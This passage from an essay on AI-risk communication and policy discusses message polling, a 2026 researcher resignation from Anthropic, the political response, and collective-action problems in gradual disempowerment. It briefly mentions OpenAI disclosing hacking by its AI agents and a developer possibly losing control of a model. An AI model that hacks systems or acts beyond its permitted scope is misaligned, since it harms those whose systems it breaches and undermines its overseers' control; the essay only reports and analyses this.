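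Concern also does not make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. Trippenbach works for a group that campaigns on AI risk, and the study measured what people said would make them act, not what they did. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

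That advice suits gradual disempowerment better than most AI risks, because the analysis includes the loss of jobs and human relationships. A campaign could describe those losses without asking anyone to imagine the end of human influence.

The options people are offered can matter as much as the message. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57 percent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no special rules for AI, but only 38 percent would ban it if the alternative came with safeguards. The institute campaigns for regulation, but its result fits Kingdon's point that public alarm needs to be paired with a proposal.

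### The attention of 2026

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that public attention to AI risk surged. Coxon's warning used the theme that had come last in the message tests a year earlier. People may care less about the theme than about who raises it, and somebody who gives up a job at a leading developer is more convincing than an advertisement.

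In the same month or soon after, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, and the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press, but he announced an AI task force on 4 October.

It is hard to credit the resignation with any of these. OpenAI had disclosed the hacking by its agents in July, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the letter on pacing before Coxon resigned. The hacking alone might have produced much of the same response. Trump's change within three weeks is the most suggestive of an effect, but he also met Xi in that time. Better evidence would be drafts or messages showing that officials changed a plan because of the resignation. Public opinion probably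 did not need changing, since a majority already favoured oversight in June under all eight wordings the AI Policy Institute (2026) tried. The surge may have mattered more by showing politicians that voters were paying attention.

Gradual disempowerment reached general news on 19 October, when CBS News ran a long article on it. The next day, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) pointed out that the original paper gives no probability or timetable for its scenario and leaves open what level of AI influence should trigger action. The article compared the paper with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies, where workers had moved towards supervising automated systems, with no consistent change in the skills they needed.

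The autumn's main decisions dealt with dangerous models, incidents and the speed of development, for which people had already drafted proposals. None was about gradual disempowerment. So far the name has mostly affected researchers, who have used it to organise formal models, proposed indexes and lists of projects. Their work may eventually make the danger measurable, but no government decision yet depends on any of the measurements.

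### Foresight and collective action

The strongest objection to relying on description, from Krueger's reply to Forethought, is that people can foresee a collective-action problem and still be unable to stop it. The water users in West Basin knew why the water level was falling and kept pumping. With the race game's original payoffs, a company does better by racing no matter what its rival does, and shared understanding alone cannot change that.

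But people can hardly agree to solve a problem before they recognise that they share it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say an international norm needs, among other things, a shared definition of the problem. The users in West Basin likewise pooled their data before they negotiated a cut.

Describing a risk can also change the payoffs. If nuclear winter is real, a country that launched a large attack would ruin its own harvests even if nobody fired back, so it would have less to gain by striking first. A developer that learns it might lose control of its next model has a similar reason for caution. Public statements by its rivals could then raise its confidence above the two-thirds it needs.

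Most actors have no such private reason to stop contributing to gradual disempowerment. An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with AI keeps the savings, while everyone shares the loss of human influence. Explaining the danger to its managers will probably not persuade them to keep the staff. It might persuade legislators, who can regulate all insurers at once, but they would also need a specific rule to vote on.
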